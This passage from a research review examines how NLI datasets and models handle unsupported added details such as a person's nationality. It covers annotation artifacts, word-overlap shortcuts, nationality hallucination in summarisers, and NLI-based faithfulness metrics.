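|---|---|---|---|
| "said the report" | 97% | More than 99.9% | 0.8% |
| "American" | 32% | 19% | 48% |
| "all year round" | 7% | 0.3% | 4% |

Independence is a reasonable assumption for a single pair if the five people are drawn at random from a large pool, but less so across a dataset, where a few busy workers may label thousands of pairs and treat additions the same way each time. Some evidence suggests that individuals have firm views. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe report in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), an earlier version of the work on explanations, that 83% of responses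 contained only one label, although annotators could choose several. A 32% vote for entailment probably reflects a split between people who accept "American" and people who do not, more than uncertainty within each person.

The last column of the table matters because Nie and colleagues relabelled only pairs on which exactly three of the original five labels had matched. A pair like the "American" one had almost an even chance of being selected. An addition that 97% of people accept would nearly always get four or five matching labels and be left out of ChaosNLI. The original vote on "said the report" was three to two, which is very unlikely if the first annotators were as willing to accept it as the later ones. The headphones pair was a similar fluke, or else the first annotators had different habits. Some flukes are bound to occur among the 10,000 pairs in each development set, and selecting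 pairs with split votes will pick them up.

Researchers cannot estimate how common accommodation is in MultiNLI from the 51 accommodation pairs among the 450, because the sample contains too many disputed additions and too few that almost everyone accepts. Readers' votes are also weak evidence about most of the training data, where the only label is usually the writer's. To measure the rate, researchers would have to draw pairs at random, including those with five matching entailment labels, and mark every unsupported detail in the hypotheses, which none of these studies did.

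### Neutral for different reasons

Neutral votes can reflect true or conflicting neutrals. Nighojkar and colleagues distinguish the two by the annotator's reasons, but the datasets they used recorded none, so they used agreement instead. They treated neutral pairs with high agreement as true neutrals and those with low agreement as conflicting, and tried cut-offs of 80% and 100%.

Nighojkar and colleagues then trained five language models to sort pairs into four classes. The models did better when the fourth class held only disputed pairs with a neutral majority label than when it held all disputed pairs. This suggests that disputed neutral pairs have something in common. In SNLI and MultiNLI, these pairs are also slightly longer and harder to read, but the researchers call that difference marginal and inconclusive.

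Annotator agreement is a poor way to classify pairs with added details, though. The "American" pair received 67 of 100 votes for neutral, which is below the 80% cut-off, so it would count as a conflicting neutral. But a conflicting neutral requires strong reasons for both entailment and contradiction, and only one person chose contradiction. The annotators disagreed over whether to label the pair entailment despite the added detail.

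When most annotators label two hypotheses neutral, people may still find the added detail likely in one and very unlikely in the other. Nighojkar and colleagues discuss Uncertain NLI, a 2020 dataset in which people used a slider to rate how likely SNLI hypotheses were. Two of the pairs had received identical votes in SNLI, with four for neutral, one for contradiction and none for entailment. In one, the premise describes a small boy in a paddling pool, and the hypothesis that he is cooling off during the summer received an average rating of 0.89. In the other, the premise describes a singer performing on stage, and the hypothesis that the singer is on the television show *American Idol* received an average of 0.01.

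The slider also has problems, since annotators seem to have been unsure where to place a neutral pair on it, and the dataset gives only averages. But the example of the boy in the pool, like the raffle, suggests that people can think a detail very likely and still decline to say that it follows.

### Support that falls short of entailment

If entailment labels sometimes let unsupported details through, another relation might suit real documents better. *Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI* (Mor-Lan and Levi, 2024) proposes one for news, called FactRel. A premise factually supports a hypothesis if learning that the premise is true makes the hypothesis more likely, undermines it if learning this makes it less likely, and is neutral otherwise. Two annotators applied both FactRel and the usual NLI labels to 1,507 pairs of sentences from 211 news articles. Both sentences in a pair came from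 the same article, and the annotators were to ignore negligible support.

Of the 293 pairs with factual support, 245 (84%) were neutral under NLI and 48 were entailments. (The published table adds up to 1,603 pairs, but this does not affect the 84%, which depends only on the supporting pairs.) Mor-Lan and Levi also applied their scheme to 500 pairs from MultiNLI, where 32% of the supporting pairs were not entailments. They attribute the difference to MultiNLI's hypotheses being written to order, whereas journalists rarely write one sentence so that another in the same article entails it.

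The news study shows that entailment misses most of the ways one news sentence can be evidence for another. But factual support is a much weaker relation than faithfulness, so the study does not show that entailment is too strict for checking summaries. In one of Mor-Lan and Levi's examples, the premise that Twitter locked Donald Trump's account for 12 hours supports the hypothesis that Facebook locked his account for 24 hours after two policy violations. The first event makes the second more likely, but a summary of a source that mentioned only Twitter would be unfaithful if it said that Facebook had locked his account.

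Factual support is an especially easy test for sentences with added details to pass, because evidence for one part of a sentence raises the probability of the whole. Suppose that eight sprinters, including Marc Dupont, had equal chances of winning the 100 metres, and that Dupont has a 10% chance of being Belgian whether or not he won. Without the source, the probability that he won and is Belgian is 1/8 × 1/10, or 1/80. The source establishes that he won, which raises the probability to 1/10. The sentence "A Belgian sprinter called Marc Dupont won the 100 metres" is now eight times as likely to be true, although the source contains no evidence that he is Belgian and he probably is not.

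## What models learn about added details from inference data

A model trained on SNLI or MultiNLI is given one label per sentence pair and learns whatever helps predict it. In the training data, hypotheses with extra information are more often neutral, and hypotheses that repeat the premise's words are more often entailed. A hypothesis that copies the premise and adds one adjective, such as "Belgian", fits both patterns, so the added information favors a prediction of neutral while the repeated words favor entailment.

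### Extra information as a sign of neutral

A worker who needed a sentence that might be true of a photo could add a detail to the caption. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, and the neutral hypothesis is that she is selling them "to help provide for her family".

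They call such by-products of the writing task annotation artifacts. To measure these artifacts, they trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test pairs and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI's. Always guessing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

To find the words that gave the label away, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

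PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and higher if they occur together more often. Words associated with the neutral label included modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", superlatives such as "favorite", and "because". Entailed hypotheses tended to use more general words than their premises, such as "animal" for a dog. Neutral hypotheses were also longer. In SNLI their median length was 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. SNLI's instructions to annotators may have encouraged this, since their example of a neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick".

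The labels can still be correct despite these artifacts. The caption, for example, does leave open why the woman is selling bamboo sticks. But a model can learn what additions usually look like without learning to compare them with the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading models of the time, and the best scored 93% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly but 73% on the rest.

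A faithfulness checker should flag extra information only if the source does not support it. A model that treated every nationality as a sign of the neutral label would reject "The Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres" even if the source called him Belgian.

Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, looked for individual pairs that might expose such habits. They built a tool that finds SNLI pairs whose label differs from the label of similar pairs, and used it with a model fine-tuned on SNLI. In one typical neutral pair, the premise describes a woman in a black dress and flat shoes waiting to cross a street, and the hypothesis is "The woman is carrying a purse". Chan and colleagues argue that if a dataset has many such pairs, a model might label any extra information neutral.

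They also found a pair where this habit would give the wrong answer. In the premise, a man "wearing only red pants" does a trick on a ladder, and the hypothesis is that he is wearing a black shirt. The word "only" rules out the shirt, so the correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted neutral. This mistake matters only to someone who uses the labels to separate contradictions from unsupported additions.

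### Shared words as a sign of entailment

Deleting words from the premise is an easy way to write a sentence that is definitely true. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

A model could learn from such data to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) describe this word-overlap heuristic in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In MultiNLI's training set, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for 89% of these pairs. In about half of the exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic.

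To test for the heuristic and two narrower versions of it, they generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The heuristics give the wrong answer for half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, labelled nearly every pair as entailment. On the pairs where the heuristics fail, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on both kinds of pair, although high word overlap may sway some annotators too.

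The training data seems to have been largely responsible. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs like those in HANS to MultiNLI, about 8% of its original size, the retrained models generally did very well on HANS. But they did not always generalize to kinds of sentence held back from training.

HANS can't test how a model handles an added word such as "Belgian", because its hypotheses contain only words from the premise. Overlap can also be partial, and a common measure of it is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. The table compares three hypotheses with the source "The sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres on Saturday".

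| Hypothesis | Shared words | Words in either text | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| The Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres | 7 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Marc Dupont is Belgian | 2 | 11 | 0.18 |

Adding "Belgian" to a sentence that otherwise repeats the source barely lowers the word overlap, and the drop gets smaller as sentences get longer. If a summary copies a sentence of 20 different words and adds one adjective, the overlap is still 20/21, or about 0.95. A model that relied on overlap would be much more likely to accept the nationality inside the copied sentence than as a separate claim.

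Partial overlap still predicts labels in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, with pairs filtered to weaken this cue. After filtering, the average similarity was still 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral. A rule that guessed the label from overlap alone was right for 57% of the unfiltered pairs, 54% of the normal version and 40% of a harder version.

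Chan and colleagues also found pairs in which the model predicted entailment for a related but unsupported hypothesis. In one premise, a large group of people is walking towards something, and most of them have backpacks. The model accepted the hypothesis that they are moving towards something that "requires the use of a backpack". In another, a wrestler jumps off the ring to hit his competitor, and the model accepted the hypothesis that two men are competing. Chan and colleagues suggest that a stereotype about wrestlers might be responsible. A model might similarly accept a nationality because it fits a name. But they found these pairs by hand and did not measure how often the model made such mistakes.

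### Tests with one inserted adjective

Pavlick and Callison-Burch's benchmark of inserted adjectives is a more direct test. Every hypothesis is a near copy of its premise, so overlap can't help a model choose the label. Always answering "not entailed" would have been right about 85% of the time. The best system tested in 2016, a small neural network, reached 87%. Memorising the usual answer for each adjective in the training data would have scored 92%, close to the human level of 93%. Another system, trained first on all of SNLI, did no better than 87%. These scores don't show whether the systems mostly accepted adjectives they should have rejected or rejected ones they should have accepted.

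In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested twelve fairly small language models, released in 2023 and 2024, on the benchmark. The models' weighted F1 scores ranged from 12.6 to 78.5 out of 100, and often fell after further training to follow instructions. LLaMA-2 7B, for example, dropped from 78.0 to 18.0. A model that always answered "not entailed" would score about 78, so even the best results may come from giving the same answer every time.

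The low scores are also hard to interpret because the order of the sentences in each pair is unclear. If the second sentence contained the added adjective, the scores mean that some models accepted most of the additions. But Dhar and colleagues describe the task as removing an adjective, as when "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record". If they presented the sentences in that order, "entailed" would usually be the right answer and the benchmark would mark it wrong.

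### Cues in models from 2026

Newer models still benefit from the cues in inference datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models in November 2026 by deleting words that a human reader would need. For each model, they calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

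For most of the models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first corrected for a tendency to give the same answer whatever the input. With every noun deleted, the seven models that answer immediately kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before answering. It kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but these figures come from only 400 pairs per dataset.

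The models might have done better on MultiNLI because they had seen it in training. To rule this out, the researchers created 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of these premises, two other language models wrote some hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers then checked the labels. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on those meant to avoid the cues (37% to 57%).

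But when the text was intact, the models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the pairs that lacked the cues. They can use cues when words are missing and still draw the right inference when they have the whole text. This is a considerable change from the 2019 models, which nearly always failed when word overlap pointed to the wrong answer, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

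Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted every adjective from the premises and hypotheses. The six models for which they give full results kept 77% to 82% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI and 64% to 75% on ANLI. A model that uses adjectives should lose some accuracy, because deleting an unsupported adjective can turn a neutral hypothesis into an entailed one. But the loss could also come from deleting adjectives in the premises, or from removing cues that an adjective provided by itself. The study did not report results for added details separately.

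### Claims checked against the wrong page

Chen and colleagues, who studied the same-situation assumption, also tested models on pairs for which it may not hold. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. An existing inference model compared the claim with every sentence in those passages. The researchers kept sentences from the wrong Wikipedia pages that the model had labelled entailment or contradiction. They labelled 1,143 randomly drawn claim-sentence pairs by hand, and a second researcher checked each label. They called the benchmark RefNLI.

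| Label | When it applies | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The texts probably share a context, and the evidence fully supports the claim | 37 |
| Contradiction | The texts probably share a context, and the evidence makes the claim unlikely | 66 |
| Ambiguous | The verdict depends on whether the texts are about the same thing | 135 |
| Neutral | The evidence cannot support or contradict the claim on any reading | 905 |

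In one of its mistakes, the model predicted entailment for the claim "Buffy the Vampire Slayer is exclusively a Japanese television series". The evidence mentions something "based on the television series" of that name, which supports only the claim that Buffy is a television series, not its nationality.

Chen and colleagues then trained the language model T5 on different combinations of five inference datasets and tested each version on RefNLI. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose model from 2023, with eight worked examples in its prompt. Precision is the share of a model's entailment predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the 37 true entailments that it finds. The last two columns give the numbers of pairs calculated from these percentages.

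| Model | Precision | Recall | Correct entailment predictions | Wrong entailment predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all five datasets | 25.8% | 89.2% | 33 | 95 |
| T5, SNLI only | 50.8% | 89.2% | 33 | 32 |
| T5, MultiNLI only | 62.7% | 86.5% | 32 | 19 |
| T5, FEVER only | 12.7% | 67.6% | 25 | 172 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 56.6% | 81.1% | 30 | 23 |

The version trained on all five datasets missed only four true entailments, but about three quarters of its entailment predictions were wrong. In faithfulness checking, each of these errors would let an unsupported claim pass. Training on more datasets did not reliably help, since the versions trained on SNLI or MultiNLI alone made far fewer of these errors. Gemini's precision was slightly lower than the MultiNLI version's, but with so few true entailments the difference could easily be due to chance.

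The low precision is partly due to how Chen and colleagues chose the pairs. One inference model had already labeled every pair as entailment or contradiction, and only 3% are true entailments. Of the 1,106 pairs that are not entailments, the version trained on all five datasets wrongly accepted 8.6% and Gemini 2.1%. These rates would probably differ for ordinary summaries, which people usually check against the right document. The results also don't separate claims about the wrong person from unsupported details about the right one.

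Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by removing entailment and contradiction pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.15 or less from the training data, because those labels might depend on the same-situation assumption. Precision for entailment rose from 25.8% to 32.3%. But because the remaining entailed pairs share more words, the filter might strengthen the link between copied wording and entailment, which would make a copied sentence with an added nationality more likely to pass as entailed.

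### Hypotheses split into atomic claims

If a source entails a sentence only when it entails every part, a model's label for the whole sentence should agree with its labels for the parts. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) tested this on 1,000 SNLI pairs, using a language model to split each hypothesis into atomic claims, about three on average. In one pair, the premise describes two young men climbing a tree, one clutching a white helmet. The hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee", which is neutral. Its atomic claims include the following.

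| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| There are two people | Entailment |
| The two people are brothers | Neutral |
| People are climbing a tree | Entailment |
| They are climbing it to get something | Neutral |
| The thing they are trying to get is a Frisbee | Neutral |

The neutral labels mark what the hypothesis adds, a family relationship and a purpose. A model's labels are consistent if they follow three rules:

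- If the whole hypothesis is entailed, every atomic claim must be entailed.
- If the whole is a contradiction, at least one atomic claim must contradict the premise.
- If the whole is neutral, at least one atomic claim must be neutral and none may be a contradiction.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested six language models. Each model first labelled the whole hypothesis. It then checked which atomic claims the hypothesis entailed and labelled those claims against the premise. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled 88.5% of the whole hypotheses correctly, and its labels were consistent for 87.9% of the pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger also rebuilt the overall label from the atomic ones, choosing entailment if every claim was entailed, contradiction if any claim was a contradiction, and neutral otherwise. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 81.9%, and the other five models lost between 2.3 and 8.5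 percentage points.

A model's labels can be consistent but wrong, for example if it accepts the unsupported detail "brothers" both in the whole hypothesis and as a separate claim. Inconsistent labels may be more informative about added details. When GPT-4o labelled a whole hypothesis as entailed, it broke the first rule 11.1% of the time by rejecting at least one claim that it had itself found in the hypothesis. It could have missed an added detail in the full sentence but noticed it in isolation, or it could have misjudged a claim that the premise supports.

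Srikanth and Rudinger examined 50 of GPT-4o's inconsistent results and suggested several possible causes, though they did not measure how much each contributes. Some errors arose when GPT-4o decided which claims the hypothesis contained. In one pair, the premise is that a man is cycling down a paved trail, and the hypothesis is that he is riding on the sidewalk. GPT-4o correctly labelled the whole hypothesis neutral, but wrongly decided that the hypothesis did not entail the claim about the sidewalk. The remaining claims were all entailed by the premise, which was inconsistent with the neutral label.

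Atomic claims can also be harder to judge than ordinary sentences. Some have unusual wording, such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich", and others use a more general word than the premise, such as "person" for "man". Splitting a sentence can make it less clear that a claim is about the person in the premise, which weakens the same-situation assumption. Missing claims are a less likely explanation, because the atomic claims covered the whole hypothesis in 49 of a separate sample of 50 pairs.

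Small errors also add up, because wrongly rejecting a single claim changes the rebuilt label from entailment to something else. If a model judged each claim correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would judge all three claims in a typical entailed hypothesis correctly only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

SNLI's own labels might also account for part of the gap. If annotators accepted an unsupported detail and labelled the whole hypothesis as entailment, a model that correctly marks the detail as neutral will produce a rebuilt label that counts as an error. The fall from 88.5% to 81.9% could therefore include cases where the atomic labels were better than the official one. To count them, researchers would need people to label each atomic claim against the premise, then check the pairs where these human labels disagree with SNLI's.

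## Wrong nationalities in machine-written summaries

Summarisation models sometimes give people nationalities that the source text does not support. One article describes Jung Lee as a well-known French writer born in Paris, but a model summarised it as "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers." Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues give this example in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), where they measured how often a person's name leads a model to state the wrong nationality.

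### Biographies with swapped names

Ladhak and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies of people from fifteen countries. Every paragraph gives the person's full name and nationality. They replaced the name with that of someone from another country and left everything else unchanged. In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, who was still "a former athlete from France" and a five-time French champion over 100 metres. The model wrote in its summary that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

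A summary counted as a nationality hallucination if it gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the one in the biography. A summary that left out nationality did not count, nor would one that called Tsukahara Chinese. The hallucination rate is the percentage of all summaries with this error, based on 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries.

They tested BART and PEGASUS, two language models from 2019, after fine-tuning on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries.

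| Origin of the inserted name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |

The error rates also depended on where the biography's subject came from. BART made the error 5% of the time when summarising an American's biography with a French name in it, and 51% of the time when the biography was of a Japanese person. On average, European names led to errors in 21% of the summaries of Asian and African biographies and 6% of the summaries of American and European ones.

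The inserted names belong to real people, so "Japanese" is true of the real Naoki Tsukahara, although it is unfaithful to the altered biography. Ladhak and colleagues doubt that BART had memorised these people's nationalities from Wikipedia, because memorisation should have produced high rates for every region. They also found a similar pattern with names from outside Wikipedia, with rates of 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French.

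### Associations between names and countries

Only the name changed, so it must have caused the errors. To find out how, Ladhak and colleagues tested the models as they were before fine-tuning. They gave each model the unfinished sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" and calculated a score for every possible country as the next word. They counted the model as right if the person's actual country scored highest.

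BART guessed the correct country for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European names, 35% of African names and 14% of names from the Americas. PEGASUS was right less often, but also did best on Asian names, at 44%. For both models, accuracy across the fifteen countries had a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the hallucination rate. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly. The more reliably a model could guess a country from a name, the more often it tended to wrongly add that country to a summary.

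A strong association does not always produce an error. PEGASUS guessed correctly for 87% of Chinese names and BART for 76%, yet PEGASUS made far fewer errors with Asian names overall. Ladhak and colleagues attribute the difference to PEGASUS being more extractive, meaning that it copies more of its wording from the source. Its copied passages averaged 8.5 words, compared with about 2 for BART. Copying "a former athlete from France" keeps the right nationality, whereas a model that composes its own sentence has to supply a country, and the name "Naoki Tsukahara" makes Japan likely.

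The training data also affects how often models make these errors. XSum's summaries are the introductory sentences that BBC journalists wrote for their articles, which often contain information missing from the rest of the article. Maynez and colleagues found such additions in 73.1% of the 500 human-written summaries they checked. A model trained to imitate these summaries learns to add details that aren't in the article. BART made fewer nationality errors when Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned it on two other news collections, whose summaries are cleaner and copy more from the articles. The correlation with the guessing test remained, at 0.91 and 0.94.

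Copying does not fully explain the hallucinations. When the researchers trained only adapters, small modules added to BART, and kept the rest of the model fixed, the overall hallucination rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7%, even though copied passages became slightly shorter. Training only the last layer reduced the rate to 4.6%, but this version copied more and its summaries were less like the journalists' own. Asian names had the highest rate in every version.

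### Sources that give no nationality

Because every biography states a nationality, most of these errors are contradictions, like variant C of the Dupont example. The experiment does not measure how often models add a nationality when the source gives none, as in variants A and B. To measure this, researchers would have to delete the nationality from each biography, along with clues such as "French champion", and count how often the summary supplied one. The rate might be higher than in the original experiment, because nothing in the text would compete with the association between name and country, or lower, because nothing would prompt the model to mention nationality. Such additions would be unfaithful and, under strict entailment, neutral, but human annotators might accept some of them, as about a third did with "American" in MultiNLI.

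### Additions that happen to be true

The best evidence on cases where the source doesn't mention a detail concerns added details in general. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. They extracted 2,838 entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, and first checked whether the article supported each one. If it did not, they searched Wikipedia or Google. They counted an addition as false if they found nothing to confirm or refute it.

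| Type of entity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false or unverifiable | 421 | 14.8% |
| In the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the added entities (441 of 862) were true. In one example, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are both correct, but neither is in the article. The title describes a person, as "Belgian" does in the Dupont summary. In another example, a dog walker finds an abandoned chameleon at Marl Park, and the summary correctly adds that the park is in Cardiff. Cao and colleagues do not give a separate figure for nationalities.

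Maynez and colleagues had found a much lower share of true additions, with over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations erroneous. They tested earlier models and judged whole summaries, so one false detail was enough to make a summary non-factual. The summary that correctly dated the London election to 2016 also invented a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin. One of these two additions is true, but the summary as a whole is false. If each addition had an independent 51% chance of being true, a summary with three of them would be entirely true only about 13% of the time.

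Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can help readers by providing background. Someone who has never heard of Juncker will understand the summary better if it includes his title. But the title is still unfaithful, because the model did not get it from the article.

Their experiments give some idea of where. For each entity, they compared two probabilities. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the entity *e* given only the rest of the summary, *c*, and the posterior also takes the source *S* into account:

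prior = P(e | c), posterior = P(e | c, S)

The average posterior was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones, so a model can assign a fairly high probability to a true addition. Many true additions had a high posterior under a model trained on XSum but a very low one under a model trained on a different news collection. Where the gap was largest, the added entity appeared an average of 2.2 times in the ten most similar XSum training articles, compared with 0.8 times in the ten most similar from the other collection. BART probably learned many of its true additions from other BBC stories.

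A detail learned this way can go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, so if a model summarized a 2024 article that again mentioned only "Mr Juncker" and added the same title, the title would be wrong, even though the model had done the same thing in both cases.

The two probabilities are also imperfect predictors of whether an entity is true. Cao and colleagues built a classifier that used them, and a check for whether the entity appears in the source, to sort entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false. Only 61% of the entities it labelled true but unsupported belonged in that category, and it identified only 56% of the false ones.

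Training a model to be factual does not necessarily make it faithful. Cao and colleagues retrained BART with a penalty for entities that their classifier judged false. By the classifier's estimate, the share of factual entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, but the share that were true but unsupported also rose, from 21.4% to 24.0%. A stronger penalty raised the factual share to 92.5%, with 22.4% still true but unsupported. This is an improvement if the goal is a factual summary, but a faithfulness checker would still have to flag more than a fifth of the entities.

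Some researchers think that checking against the source alone is unfair to human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than those by language models when four automated methods checked them against outside sources. Earlier studies that checked only against the source had favoured the models. The paper's explanation is that people more often add background on purpose, while models more often invent it. This difference is a good reason to measure factuality as well as faithfulness.

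Annotation schemes differ on what to call such details. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses "fabricated" only for content that neither the document nor world knowledge supports. The scoring instructions in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) forbid outside knowledge and require the judge to treat the input as true even if it is nonsense, so an added detail counts as unsupported whether or not it is true.

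### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have tested whether current models add a nationality to a summary when the source gives none. The closest studies test related errors, mostly in older models.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, returned to the swapped biographies with a training method meant to make summarisers less sensitive to small changes in the input. The model first converts the article into a numerical representation, *e*. The method then shifts it in the direction that most increases the model's error, *L*:

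e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

Here ε sets the size of the shift. The model learns to produce the reference summary from the altered representation, e′. Training this way reduced BART's overall rate of nationality errors from 5.6% to 1.8%, and its rate for Asian names from 13.4% to 4.4%. The summaries also became somewhat less similar to the journalists' own, as measured by ROUGE-1, a score for shared words, which fell from 43.5 to 40.0. Paraphrasing the training articles by translating them into German and back reduced the overall error rate only to 4.0%.

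The starting rate of 5.6% is less than half the 12.9% that Ladhak and colleagues measured for BART, although both groups used versions fine-tuned on XSum. The error rate evidently depends on details of training and testing as well as on the type of model. Flan-T5, which was trained on a wide range of instructions, had an error rate of only 0.8% without the new method. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the instruction training helped, but Flan-T5 also differs from BART in other ways. They did not test decoder-only models, the type used in most recent chatbots.

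Newer models can still guess nationalities from names. In *NameBERT* (2026), Ming, Shi and Hu gave GPT-5 only names and asked it to choose among 99 countries. It was right 58.6% of the time, and 79.1% when they merged the countries into 12 groups. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that language models also make assumptions about users' cultures from their names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash identified the ethnicity suggested by anonymised résumés almost perfectly, mainly from the languages that applicants listed. But a model that can infer an attribute when asked will not necessarily add it to a summary.

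Ming and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's wrong answers to 1,041 factual questions whose answers were people's names, to see whether it would, for example, give an English name when it failed to recall a Japanese one. GPT-4o answered only 33.6% of the questions correctly, but its wrong names came from the various groups in roughly the same proportions as the right answers. This suggests that its errors did not strongly favour any one group, though individual errors could still have crossed groups if English names replaced Japanese ones about as often as the reverse. The questions came without a source text, so the test measures factuality and does not bear directly on faithfulness.

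In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested summaries of sources that contained deliberate mistakes. In their illustration, a student calls Confucius a US philosopher, and the model's summary changes the nationality to "Chinese". They altered entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and counted how often a model restored the original. GPT-4o did so for 5.35% of the altered entities, and for 11.81% when they altered only entities in the first quarter of a text. Both percentages are of all altered entities, including those the summaries left out, so the rate among those mentioned must be higher. Smaller models generally made fewer corrections, perhaps because they store fewer facts.

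The corrected summaries are true but unfaithful, like the one with Juncker's title, except that they also conflict with their sources. Li and colleagues roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o made such corrections by telling it to use only the given text and not its own knowledge. The same instruction might also discourage a model from adding "Belgian" when it summarizes an article that gives no nationality, but their experiment tested only corrections, not added details.

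## Testing entailment models as faithfulness metrics

An NLI metric computes a faithfulness score from the label probabilities of a model trained on NLI data. For each pair of texts, the model outputs probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction that add up to 1. A summary and its source contain many sentence pairs, so the metric also needs a rule for combining these probabilities into a single score or verdict. If a metric accepts a summary that adds an unsupported nationality, the cause may be the model's probabilities, the rule, or the labels in the model's training data.

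### The formula from 2019

Falke and colleagues used a formula that later metrics have largely kept. Let N(d, s) be the probability, according to the model, that source sentence d entails summary sentence s. For a document D and a summary S with n sentences, the score is

σ(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max_{d∈D} N(d, sⱼ)

The metric compares each summary sentence with every source sentence and keeps the highest entailment probability, because one source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence. It then averages these probabilities over the summary, because every summary sentence should have support.

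Averaging sentence scores is more lenient than the definition of faithfulness. Suppose two sentences of a summary score 0.95 and the third, which invents something, scores 0.05. The summary averages 0.65, so it would rank above another whose three sentences each score 0.60, even though none of the other summary's sentences is clearly unsupported. Taking the minimum would give 0.05 and 0.60 and reverse the order.

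Taking the maximum entailment score over single source sentences can cause false alarms, because the support for a summary sentence may be spread across the source. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, discuss a summary that begins "German airline Lufthansa has launched a fresh legal challenge". One sentence of the article reports the legal challenge, and another, six sentences later, calls Lufthansa "the German airline". The source supports the nationality, but no single sentence entails the whole statement. Zhang and colleagues checked four datasets for such cases and found that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combined material from more than one source sentence.

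The formula uses only the entailment probability, so neutral and contradictory sentences both score low, as Falke's footnote about absent information requires. Stating Dupont's nationality without support from the source should therefore lower the score.

### Choosing between candidate summaries

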